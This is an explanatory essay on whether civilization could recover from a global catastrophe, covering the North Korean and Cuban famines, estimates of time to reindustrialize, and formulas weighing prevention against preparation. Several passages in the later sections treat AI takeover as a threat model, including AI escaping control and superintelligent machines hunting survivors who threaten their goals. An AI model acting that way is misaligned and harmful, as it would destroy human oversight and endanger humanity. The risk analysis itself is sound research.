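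Williams and colleagues estimate that North Korea's grain harvest fell from 8 million tonnes in 1990 to 2.5 million in 1996, a drop of 69 percent. Friedrichs puts the drop in rice and maize at almost 50 percent between 1991 and 1998. Even this smaller drop is slightly more than the 35 to 48 percent that Moersdorf and colleagues predict for staple crops with no industrial inputs, although North Korea still had some. Weather accounts for part of the difference, but the Moersdorf model may also underestimate the loss in countries that farm poor land with heavy inputs.

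Early guesses at the number of deaths from North Korea's famine ran from 200,000 to 3 million or more, according to Goodkind and West (2001), who narrowed the range to between 600,000 and 1 million, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. In *Demographic Changes in North Korea*, Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) reconstructed the country's population trends and attributed fewer deaths to the famine, between 240,000 and 420,000. They attributed 600,000 to 850,000 deaths to the general decline in living conditions between 1993 and 2008.

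Cuba had imported about half its food. *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* reports that the food energy available per person fell by 40 percent. In surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos, average intake dropped from 2,899 kcal a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*. Repeated measurements of adults in Cienfuegos, reported in *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden* (2013), confirm that people lost weight. Anemia and tuberculosis became more common, vitamin shortages led to an epidemic of optic nerve damage, and more people died of infections. But there was no mass starvation, and the economy fully recovered some time after 2000.

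Friedrichs gives most of the credit to ordinary Cubans. Extended families shared homes, often in neighborhoods where they had lived for generations, and people relied on relatives and neighbors. About 4 percent of farmers had kept their own land after the revolution, and they still knew how to farm with little fuel or fertilizer. Former farmers who had moved to the cities helped turn empty lots into gardens. The government legalized parts of the informal economy and encouraged people to grow food.

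North Korea's government protected the army and the elite. Between 1990 and 1996, the country's diesel supply fell from 750,000 tonnes a year to about 300,000, but the military's share fell only from 200,000 to 160,000. That left 140,000 tonnes for farming, transport and industry, which was only as much as the farms alone needed. Williams and colleagues calculate that importing the diesel the farms lacked would have cost no more than $32 million a year. The state food distribution system also collapsed, as Feffer describes in *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine* (2006).

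These political differences surely mattered, but two countries are too few to show how much. The food shortages also differed in size. A harvest of 2.5 million tonnes would give each of some 22 million North Koreans about 1,100 kcal of grain a day, before subtracting seed and losses or adding other food and aid. That is far below what Cubans ate in their worst year. Cuba also had a warm climate and money from tourists, relatives abroad and foreign investors. Both countries received international aid. After a global catastrophe, most of this outside money and aid would disappear.

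Cuba's experience suggests that a population can survive for a few years on somewhat less than the standard 2,100 kcal a day if people share the shortage fairly evenly, although the intake figures may be too low because people often underreport what they eat in surveys. North Korea's famine killed several hundred thousand people, a few percent of the population, but the government survived and later built nuclear weapons. Hunger on that scale therefore need not bring down a state, but a severe nuclear winter could threaten most of a country's people.

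A government short of fuel may also go to war for it. Friedrichs gives the example of Japan, which imported 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States. Japan responded to the American embargo of 1941 by attacking Pearl Harbor and moving to seize the oil of the East Indies. After a nuclear war, a country with failing harvests and a working army might try to take food or fuel in the same way.

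### How long societies took to become complex

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, makes what he calls an educated guess at how long survivors who had lost even farming would take to return to an industrial society. He divides the process into three stages and estimates the length of each from how long it typically took in the past.

| Stage | Estimated time | Main evidence |
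|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Early farming sites in the Near East; radiocarbon dates |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | Seshat data |
| Pre-industrial state to industrial society | 500 years | Share of workers in farming since 1300 |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. For the first stage, Jehn draws partly on a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues, which used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to gauge population. Most populations recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years, and the slowest took 2,000. Populations that had declined more often recovered faster, so Jehn suspects that modern civilization, which has little experience of such declines, might recover slowly.

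The second estimate comes from Wand and Hoyer, who tracked the complexity of societies in 23 regional series from Seshat. Complexity typically rose slowly at first, then faster, then leveled off, and the rise took about 2,500 years. Jehn found no specific study for the last stage. He dates its start to around 1500, when the share of people working in farming began to fall, and counts 300 years of slow change followed by 200 years of fast change.

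Most of these figures measure how long people took to develop something for the first time, which is a poor guide to how long recovering it would take. The first farmers had to turn wild grasses into wheat and wild oxen into cattle, but survivors could start with both if they had not eaten all the seed and livestock. Wand and Hoyer also ended a region's data series when an outside power conquered the region, so their curve mainly describes uninterrupted growth. Survivors who kept their farms and some local government would start well along that curve, so the 500-year stage is the most relevant to them. Surviving books and machines might shorten it.

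The estimates could also be too short, because they assume that each stage succeeds. Modern humans lived for most of their roughly 200,000 years without farming, and a stable, warm climate may have finally made farming possible. Jehn warns that climate change could end that stability. He considers the second stage the most dependable, since complex states arose independently in several parts of the world. Industrialization arguably began only once, in Britain, so its timing is weak evidence of whether it would happen again.

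### Differences between past and future survivors

According to Jehn, 50 to 80 percent of people worked in farming before industrialization. When a state collapsed, most of its people could still eat from nearby fields. In the richest countries today, only a few percent of workers farm, and most people depend on transported food. The fall of an ancient empire is therefore a poor guide to how many modern people would die, even if it offers some evidence about how their descendants might rebuild.

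Cuba and North Korea are better guides here, because both had mostly urban populations and industrial farms. Cuba was fortunate that some people still remembered older methods. In countries where farmers gave up working animals several generations ago, few people could teach others to farm with them, and beginners would have to learn during a famine.

Future survivors would also have advantages that no earlier society had. They would know that germs cause disease and that legumes enrich soil, and they could melt down metal from ruins instead of mining ore. This would help little during the first winter of food shortages, but it could shorten the later recovery by centuries.

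No past collapse covered the whole world, so survivors could usually learn from neighbors. The Greeks lost writing after about 1200 BC and regained it about four centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in only 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Progress can still be slow with an example nearby. Friedrichs points out that the American South took about a century after the Civil War to catch up economically with the North.

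Recovery after a global catastrophe could therefore depend heavily on whether at least one industrial region, perhaps Australia and New Zealand, kept working. Other survivors could then buy its machines and train with its engineers. Judging by the Chinese and American examples, catching up might take 50 to 100 years. If no such region survived, people would have to rebuild industry from books and wreckage, which no society has ever done.

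## Arguments and estimates about rebuilding industrial society

Researchers who estimate the chance of rebuilding industry after a worldwide collapse reason from earlier history and from the resources survivors would still have. Most think some people would survive, but they are less sure that the survivors' descendants would rebuild steel mills, power grids and chemical plants.

### Whether anyone would survive

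In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez imagines three catastrophes after which electricity, piped water, industrial farming and government fail almost everywhere for more than six months. She asks whether humanity would then die out within about a generation.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
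|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war that also used biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She calls extinction "fairly likely" in one sentence about the worst case, but unlikely in both her summary and her conclusion, so "fairly likely" is probably a slip. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if the climate and infrastructure are unharmed.

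She is optimistic only about humanity avoiding extinction. In the mildest case she doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, but if it did, she expects hunger and fighting to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. A commenter on her analysis argues that such a collapse makes little sense, because the surviving half of the population would inherit all the farms, oil wells and food stores, and half the workforce could still bring in the main crops. That seems right if the infrastructure is intact.

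Part of Luisa Rodriguez's case rests on the "grace period", the science writer Lewis Dartnell's term for the time when survivors can live on leftover food, fuel and tools while they learn to farm. With only 800,000 people left, supplies would spoil before anyone could use them up, so the period could last more than a decade. With billions left, she estimates it would last several months to a year. In an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said that billions of survivors would have only a week or two of grain. That looks like a mistake, since the grain stocks that the FAO forecasts would feed 4 billion people for more than a year.

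Survivors might not learn to feed themselves fast enough. Franklin's well-equipped expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived by methods the explorers had never learned. Rodriguez answers that between 1 and 2 billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves. She also checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the facts whose absence had doomed several such expeditions. Her point about subsistence farmers is stronger, because reading how to do something is much easier than doing it while hungry.

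The rest of her case is arithmetic. A population of 100 to 1,000 people has enough genetic variety to recover. If each of *n* groups of survivors has a chance *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

chance of extinction = pⁿ

If the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that they all die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same risk per group, it rises to 45 percent. But Rodriguez would put the risk to a group of that size at 90 percent at most, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

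As Rodriguez acknowledges, these figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked. A disease that persisted in animals or a longer winter than expected could threaten all of them at once. If there is a 5 percent chance that a single cause kills everyone, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent, however many groups there are. Her analysis also leaves out a second, separate catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* warns that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

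### Could industry begin again?

*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) summarizes a talk by the philosopher Karim Jebari. He argued that survivors would probably return to farming, but that there is much less reason to expect industry to follow, because farming arose independently in several places and industry only once. China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients of an industrial revolution, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but neither had one, so Britain may simply have been lucky.

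MichaelA suggests that industry may have spread too fast for a second society to develop it independently. Societies could take up farming independently, thousands of years apart, but factories and steam engines reached other countries within decades. A commenter adds that people took hundreds of thousands of years to begin farming and only about 10,000 more to industrialize. MichaelA replies that the number of people alive in each period may matter more than the number of years. If so, a small surviving population would be slow to invent anything.

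But survivors would not have to invent much. David Manheim, another commenter, argues that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress was possible. Survivors would know that people had once flown and had talked across oceans, and they would have machines to take apart. This is the best answer to Jebari, because it makes the first industrial revolution a poor model for a second. Survivors would still need fuel for their engines and customers for their goods, though, and historians disagree about how much these mattered the first time.

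Rodriguez reviews that disagreement in a second analysis, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* Some historians think growing markets were enough for industrialization and that Rome or Song China could have achieved it. Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines before its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Others think industry also needed colonies and abundant coal, or a rare culture of invention. According to one theory, British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers paid for themselves. After a collapse, scarce labor would favor machines, but there would be few people to buy what the machines made.

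To turn this into numbers, Rodriguez treats industrialization as an event that is equally likely in every year once people farm. If the average wait is *m* years, then:

chance of industrializing within *t* years = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Her best guess for *m*, 10,000 years, gives a 63 percent chance of industrializing within 10,000 years, roughly the time it originally took. Her pessimistic value, 90,000 years, gives about 10 percent. A single industrial revolution could easily have happened under either value, so the historical record cannot settle whether the typical wait is 10,000 or 90,000 years.

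### Coal, wood, metal and climate

Britain industrialized on coal that miners could reach with hand tools, and people have since burned much of the fuel that was easiest to extract. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) thinks a society starting again without that fuel would find it very difficult to industrialize, but he does not call it impossible.

Dartnell is concerned about how survivors would produce enough heat. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, a blog post that quotes his essay, includes his point that mirrors can concentrate sunlight to raise steam but can hardly match a blast furnace. People would have to burn something, though it need not be a fossil fuel. He is also concerned about the order in which inventions came. Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel, and engineers took many years to improve them. Dartnell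 doubts that anyone would have built such wasteful prototypes without easily mined coal, in a passage reprinted under the more pessimistic title *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016). He also asks whether a society could make an internal combustion engine without first learning on steam. Survivors with a good steam engine to copy might skip the worst prototypes, but they would still have to machine the parts.

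The essay is a thought experiment about a world without coal, but in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, Dartnell says that survivors could still dig plenty of coal from open pits, though they would struggle to get much oil. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, a surface mine that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. The mine depends on explosives, giant excavators and railways, so people with shovels would get only a small fraction of that, but they would need only a small fraction at first. A lack of coal could still be an obstacle for survivors far from such a deposit, or if the collapse came after another century or two of mining.

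Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, and Brazil still makes a good deal of its steel this way. But growing enough wood takes a lot of land. Rodriguez puts the average European's energy use at about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If a hectare of woodland grows 3 dry tonnes of wood a year, supplying one European would take nearly 3 hectares, or more than 5 if people made the wood into charcoal, which wastes at least half of the wood's energy. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, which is half a hectare per person today, but would be about 5 if 90 percent of people had died and about 50 if 99 percent had. Wood could therefore supply the early industry of a small population, but not a modern standard of living for billions. Dartnell expects forests to spread over abandoned farms within a decade or two. But as the population grew, people would run short of wood, as the English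 did near their towns in the sixteenth century.

Wind and falling water could do much of the work that doesn't need great heat. Dartnell imagines a medieval-style windmill driving a generator, which a blacksmith could build with the right instructions. Researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little more than one European's total energy use. That would be useful for lighting, radio and small workshops, but running a steel industry would take a great many windmills.

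Survivors could salvage some of the other materials they would need, but not all. Some of the steel in ruined cities could last for centuries, and salvaged tools would save time. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years to develop, but survivors could use a salvaged one to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop starting from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, although other people grew his food. Sulfur, which chemists need to make sulfuric acid, would be harder to get than it was the first time, because miners have taken most of the easily mined volcanic deposits. Survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew enough chemistry. Rubber would have to come from the tropics by trade.

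Farm soils look like less of a constraint. Crushed bones could supply phosphorus on a small scale, and Rodriguez thinks phosphate deposits will last for centuries. If survivors farmed as well as the British did after their agricultural revolution, each farm worker could support five other people.

She worries more about climate. When she released her second analysis, more than two years after drafting it, she warned that some of it was probably wrong. She also said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could, for hundreds of thousands of years, make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. In the interviews that 80,000 Hours collected, the environmental writer Mark Lynas says he thinks people could still grow crops in the far north after 6°C of warming. That would probably prevent extinction, but a few Arctic farming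 regions might be too small and isolated to support much industry.

### Books, seeds and skills

Dartnell and Rodriguez both stress knowledge that is easy to apply. People who know about germs will boil water, wash their hands and dig latrines away from wells. Sugar, salt and clean water can save someone dying of diarrhea. Rebuilding industry takes a longer chain of skills: firing clay to make kilns, using them to make lime, glass and better bricks, making charcoal and acids, working metal, and turning motion into electricity with magnets and wire.

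Much of the knowledge needed to rebuild industry is in books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 700,000 of them are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in very dry countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries. But these figures don't account for what the libraries hold. Survivors could learn hygiene and some basic science from a village library of novels and schoolbooks, but not how to run a blast furnace.

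After the Second World War, Harvard University's president, James Conant, who had watched the first nuclear test, asked the chief librarian about putting the record of civilization on microfilm and burying about ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped it, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive. A modern version could be much smaller, because survivors would need a few hundred well-tested manuals far more than the whole record. Dartnell suggests preparing construction plans for simple wind and water turbines, with wiring diagrams for the generators.

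A language model that runs offline on a laptop could usefully supplement the manuals by answering questions they don't cover. It would work only as long as the laptop and its power supply lasted, and beginners would find it hard to spot its mistakes. Survivors would do best to use it early and copy the advice that worked onto paper.

If people lost farming altogether, their descendants would need seeds as well as books. Many countries keep seed vaults, and some hold traditional varieties. To use them, someone would have to know where the vaults were and reach them while the seed was still alive.

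Written instructions leave out a lot of what skilled workers know. The Romans left huge concrete buildings standing, yet builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824. People on one group of Pacific islands forgot how to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such losses to small populations. Most pupils turn out a little worse than their teacher, so a skill survives only if there are enough pupils that at least one equals or surpasses the teacher. A small population can therefore lose skills for generations, even when examples of the work survive.

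Rodriguez is somewhat reassured that the most valuable knowledge tends to be the most widely shared. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, she notes that many people know about germs, though few are brain surgeons. Even if 99 percent of people died, the world would still have many chemists with doctorates. She would start to expect whole critical occupations to disappear only if about 99.99 percent died. But no single person knows how to run a power grid, and a thousand experts scattered across six continents could not run one together without telephones.

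The population would also take time to recover. At 2.2 percent a year, the fastest growth ever recorded, a population that had lost 90 percent of its people would return to its old size in about 100 years. Rodriguez also considers 1 percent a year, a rate she associates with farming societies, at which recovery would take about 240 years. That is still optimistic, because the world's population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year between AD 1 and 1700. At 0.1 percent, recovery would take about 2,300 years. Survivors with spare land and a knowledge of hygiene could probably grow in number much faster than that, but not if they kept today's low birth rates.

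### Estimates of the chance of recovery

The most detailed calculation is in Rodriguez's second analysis. She starts with the average wait for an industrial revolution and divides it by factors representing the advantages and disadvantages survivors would have.

| What would differ the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
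| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster. An estimate of 10,000 years falls to between 100 and 3,700 years, and the pessimistic estimate of 90,000 years falls to between 1,000 and 33,000. Nearly all of the minimum estimated speedup comes from the figure for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that figure, the combined factor is about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could take longer than the original process did.

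She then asks whether humanity would last that long. Studies of the fossil record suggest that the natural extinction risk for the genus *Homo* has been below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, she gives humanity a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of surviving until it recovers. A more cautious limit, based only on how long *Homo sapiens* has existed, is 1 in 14,000 a year. She says this gives a 32 to 93 percent chance for the pessimistic recovery times, but at that rate the chance of surviving a 33,000-year wait would be below 10 percent.

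The high figures also leave out most of the ways recovery could fail. In the calculation, humanity always recovers if it survives long enough, so a ruined climate or a lack of fuel can only delay recovery. If there were a 10 percent chance that conditions made industry permanently impossible, the chance of recovery would be at most 90 percent, however low the natural extinction rate was.

According to a later discussion of *What We Owe the Future*, its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a 95 percent chance of recovery with coal and 90 percent without it. Losing the coal would therefore double the chance of failure, from 5 to 10 percent, and he uses this as an argument for leaving coal in the ground. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse, says in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* that he finds both extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable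 collapse unlikely.

Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, is less confident. He says in 80,000 Hours' collection that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 percent and others at 10 percent. He thinks recovery could fail, but notes that civilizations arose independently more than five times. People may disagree partly because they assume different starting points. Ord has in mind a world with no civilization, as 15,000 years ago, and finds it hard to see how a nuclear war could lead to that. A fall to the technology of 1500 is much easier to imagine, but the repeated rise of civilizations is weak evidence about whether people at that level would industrialize.

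Denkenberger is fairly optimistic about recovery, but in the same collection he lists several ways it could fail. A disease might wipe out the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize. The disaster might favor ruthless survivors who could not trust strangers enough to build large societies, or it might permanently damage human intelligence. He doesn't claim that any of these is likely, but they show how an estimate based on coal and books could leave out the most important factor.

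All these numbers are personal judgments, and some rest on very little work. Rodriguez reports spending five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern systems, one or two on conflict, and about an hour on whether survivors would withstand natural disasters. The optimists' agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because Dartnell supervised both of Rodriguez's analyses, MacAskill advised on them, and Rodriguez and Dartnell both contributed to MacAskill's book. Recovery seems more likely than not after a collapse that leaves many millions of people and a stable climate, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish a 75 percent chance from a 95 percent one.

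### Going through the dangerous period again

A society that regained today's technology would also regain the ability to destroy itself. Sasha Cooper, who writes about the long-term future, argues that estimates should therefore extend beyond recovery. Cooper's models run until a civilization either dies out or has settlements around more than one star, which Cooper treats as practically safe from extinction.

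In the simplest model, a civilization moves between a few states: a struggle for survival, a preindustrial society, an industrial society and a "time of perils". In the time of perils, it can build things such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or dangerous AI, but has no self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth. From there it can reach safety, die out, or collapse and start again. The probability of each move stays the same no matter how often the civilization has collapsed before.

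The structure is easier to see with made-up numbers. Let *s* be the chance of getting safely through the time of perils, *c* the chance of collapsing during it, and *r* the chance that a collapsed society returns to it. The chance *P* of eventually reaching safety, starting from the time of perils, is then:

P = s + c × r × P, which gives P = s ÷ (1 − c × r)

If *s* is 50 percent, *c* is 40 percent and *r* is 90 percent, *P* is about 78 percent. A society that has just collapsed must first recover, so its chance is 90 percent of *P*, or about 70 percent.

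A second model lets the odds change with each collapse. Cooper expects them to get worse, because every civilization uses the easiest resources first. The first society to rebuild might have coal, but the next probably would not, and phosphate for fertilizer might run short after two or three rounds of rebuilding. In one example, the second attempt has a 40 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of another collapse. The chance of recovering from that collapse is 80 percent, and a third and last attempt then has a 30 percent chance of success. With the same 90 percent chance of recovering from the first collapse, the chance of reaching safety after that collapse is about 47 percent, down from 70 percent. The odds could also improve for a time if people who remembered a catastrophe were more careful with dangerous technology. A very long gap between civilizations would let forests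 grow back and carbon dioxide leave the air.

The third model divides the time of perils into years of progress, so it also accounts for smaller setbacks. If the risk of collapse is 0.2 percent a year, an economic depression that sets progress back ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk.

Cooper first presented the models without estimates for most of these probabilities, so they are more useful for organizing the question than for answering it. They also assume that settling space would make safety achievable. In 80,000 Hours' collection, Zach Weinersmith, co-author of a book on space settlement, estimates that a Mars colony able to outlive Earth would need about a million people, perhaps many more, and thinks heavy traffic in space could add to the danger. Better institutions on Earth might end the time of perils sooner. Either way, survivors of an AI-triggered catastrophe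 who rebuilt everything would eventually have to deal with AI again.

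## How the chance of recovery should change the weight given to a risk

If survivors would probably rebuild, a catastrophe costs the long-term future much less than extinction would, even if it kills most people alive. How much less depends on how likely recovery is and how good the rebuilt society would be. A simple formula combines them:

expected long-term loss = p × [(1 − r) + r × d]

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* is the probability of recovery if it happens, and *d* is the fraction by which a recovered future is worse than a future without the catastrophe. The result is a share of the value the long-term future would otherwise have. The formula counts all of that value as lost if people never recover, which has probability 1 − *r*, and only the fraction *d* as lost if they do. Counting all of it as lost is a simplification, since people who farmed for thousands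 of years without industry could still have good lives. The formula also leaves out the people who die in the catastrophe itself.

Preparation raises *r*, and prevention lowers *p*. If Δ stands for a change, they save:

saving from preparation = p × (1 − d) × Δr

saving from prevention = [(1 − r) + r × d] × Δp

Preparation helps only if the catastrophe happens, so its value is proportional to *p*. When it brings about a recovery, it gains a future worth 1 − *d*. Prevention avoids the whole average loss from a catastrophe, which is the part in brackets. Prevention and preparation each make the other less useful. For example, halving *p* halves the value of any increase in *r*.

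### An illustrative example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI-triggered catastrophe has a probability of 2 percent, the chance of recovery is 90 percent, and a recovered future would be 5 percent worse. The average loss from such a catastrophe is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent of the future's value, and multiplying by 2 percent gives an expected loss of 0.29 percent. An AI takeover with the same probability and no chance of recovery has an expected loss of 2 percent, about seven times as much.

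Raising the chance of recovery from 90 to 92 percent saves 0.038 percent of the future's value. Cutting the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8 percent, saves 0.029 percent. Prevention would have to cut that probability by about 13 percent to save as much as the better chance of recovery. Cutting the probability of a takeover by a fiftieth would save slightly more than either of the first two changes. The best use of money depends on what each option costs, and researchers have published rough estimates of those costs.

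The next table keeps *p* at 2 percent and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance of recovery (r) | How much worse the future is (d) | Expected loss | Saved by raising r by 2 points | Saved by cutting p by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.195% | 0.038% | 0.020% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.290% | 0.038% | 0.029% |
| 75% | 5% | 0.575% | 0.038% | 0.058% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.200% | 0.040% | 0.020% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.740% | 0.028% | 0.074% |
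| 90% | −5% (better) | 0.110% | 0.042% | 0.011% |

If recovery is less likely, preventing a catastrophe is more valuable, but raising the chance of recovery, *r*, by one percentage point is worth the same. It may be easier to raise *r* when it is low, because going from 75 to 77 percent removes 8 percent of the remaining chance of failure, while going from 95 to 97 percent removes 40 percent.

The quality of the recovered future can matter more than the chance of recovery. If the chance of recovery is 90 percent, a recovered future that is 11 percent worse than it would have been without the catastrophe adds as much to the expected loss as the chance of never recovering. If the chance of recovery is 98 percent, the recovered future only has to be 2 percent worse for the two to be equal.

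Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 0.1 percent chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. These estimates imply that humanity would recover from about 98 percent of full-scale nuclear wars. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 percent, a hundred times the existential risk from nuclear war. But if every recovery left the future 5 percent worse, the expected loss from nuclear war would rise to about 0.35 percent of the future's value, and the risk from AI would be only about 30 times as large.

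### Would a rebuilt world be better or worse?

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead gives several reasons to expect a worse future after a catastrophe. Over the last few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, became democratic, tolerated more opinions and grew less violent. Historians don't agree on what caused this progress, so nobody can be confident that it would resume after a disaster. Science also depends on skills that researchers teach each other in person, in a fairly small number of places. If a catastrophe destroyed those places, authoritarian states might become much stronger than open ones.

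More war could follow, with worse weapons. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons program, and a divided, suspicious world might have several such programs. Beckstead also worries that less capable scientists, working for a dictatorship in a violent world, would be more likely to build an AI that escaped control.

The effect on open societies depends on who survives. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, which could probably feed themselves after a large nuclear war, are all stable democracies. Their influence could grow if their institutions survived the years of isolation.

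There are also arguments that a rebuilt world would be better. A catastrophe might make survivors take the next danger more seriously. It might also set industry back further than science and ethics, so people would be wiser by the time they could build advanced AI. A commenter on Beckstead's essay points out that the Black Death raised wages, weakened serfdom and encouraged labor-saving inventions in Western Europe.

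Beckstead replies that the Black Death came before the rapid progress he is worried about losing. He expects a catastrophe to make people more careful only about similar risks. The flu pandemic of 1918, for example, made people more careful about pandemics, but not about nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a war that began with an AI system's false alarm might lead survivors to keep AI out of missile warning systems without making them cautious about AI in general. As for delay, he thinks much of the work on making a technology safe is hard to do decades before the technology exists. He admits that his overall judgment would be hard to justify formally.

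The size of the danger from AI limits how much a delay could help. Suppose that without the catastrophe there is a 10 percent chance of losing the whole future to an AI takeover, so the future keeps 90 percent of its value on average. If a rebuilt society faced only an 8 percent chance, its future would be about 2 percent better. If it faced a 15 percent chance, its future would be about 6 percent worse. Even if the survivors removed the danger completely, their future would be only 11 percent better, which would just offset a 10 percent chance of never recovering.

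Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity on the present path would value delay more. With such odds, a catastrophe could even improve the long-term future according to the formula. This is no reason to welcome one, because the formula leaves out billions of deaths, and governments could get the same delay by agreeing to slow AI development.

A different argument is that *d* is close to zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible one over time, so a setback would hardly matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects this. A permanent world dictator, for example, might learn what was morally best and not care. The essay also argues that people may soon make choices that last indefinitely, such as who controls advanced AI. If so, a catastrophe could do permanent harm by changing who is in power when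 those choices are made.

The essay divides the value of any action into the change in the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and the change in how good the future is if people avoid it. In one example, a strong world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction but make the future 5 percent worse through authoritarian control. The future would keep 95 percent of its value with this government and 99 percent without it, so creating the government would be worse overall.

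Emergency food plans could involve the same trade. Suppose that harsh military rationing raised the chance of recovery from 90 to 92 percent, but the regime never gave up power and made the recovered future 10 percent worse instead of 5 percent worse. The expected value of the future after the catastrophe would fall from 85.5 to 82.8 percent. A plan that feeds people through elected governments and ordinary markets, where these still work, could both raise *r* and lower *d*.

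A somewhat worse future seems more likely than a better one, because a famine could quickly destroy institutions that took centuries to build. But nobody has measured *d*, and a guess of 5 percent is no better supported than a guess of 1 or 20 percent.

### What should come first

Some researchers would put extinction and AI takeover ahead of everything else. The AI researcher Krueger (2026) thinks that human extinction could be more likely than not, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He is right about that case, but food plans are meant for futures in which humanity survives. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60 percent leaves a 40 percent chance of a future in which a food plan might be useful.

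A more general version of this position assumes that humanity has a high chance of recovering from other disasters. GiveWell quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that enough people would survive most catastrophes for the species to continue, but that superintelligent machines could seek out survivors who threatened their goals.

Beckstead disagrees about the other disasters because they are much more likely than extinction. If a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is 20 times as likely as one that kills everyone, and civilization fails to recover from the smaller pandemic 5 percent of the time, the two are equally important for the long-term future. He thinks AI may be an exception, because extinction from AI might be about as likely as a lesser AI disaster.

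Giving a takeover no chance of recovery also assumes that a future run by AI would be worthless. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman notes that an AI takeover would be more likely to end humanity than technological civilization, so the long-term loss depends on how good the AI civilization would be. If it kept a fifth of the value, the loss from the takeover in the earlier example would be 1.6 percent instead of 2, still more than five times the loss from the AI-triggered catastrophe.

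In their chapter on government spending, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have good reason to reduce the risk of global catastrophe even if they give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. Using cautious official figures for the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefit is $646 billion.

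The 0.1-point estimate is a judgment, though the paper describes 0.5 as more realistic. Over 90% of the itemized cost goes to preventing pandemics, so the calculation does not test the value of emergency food.

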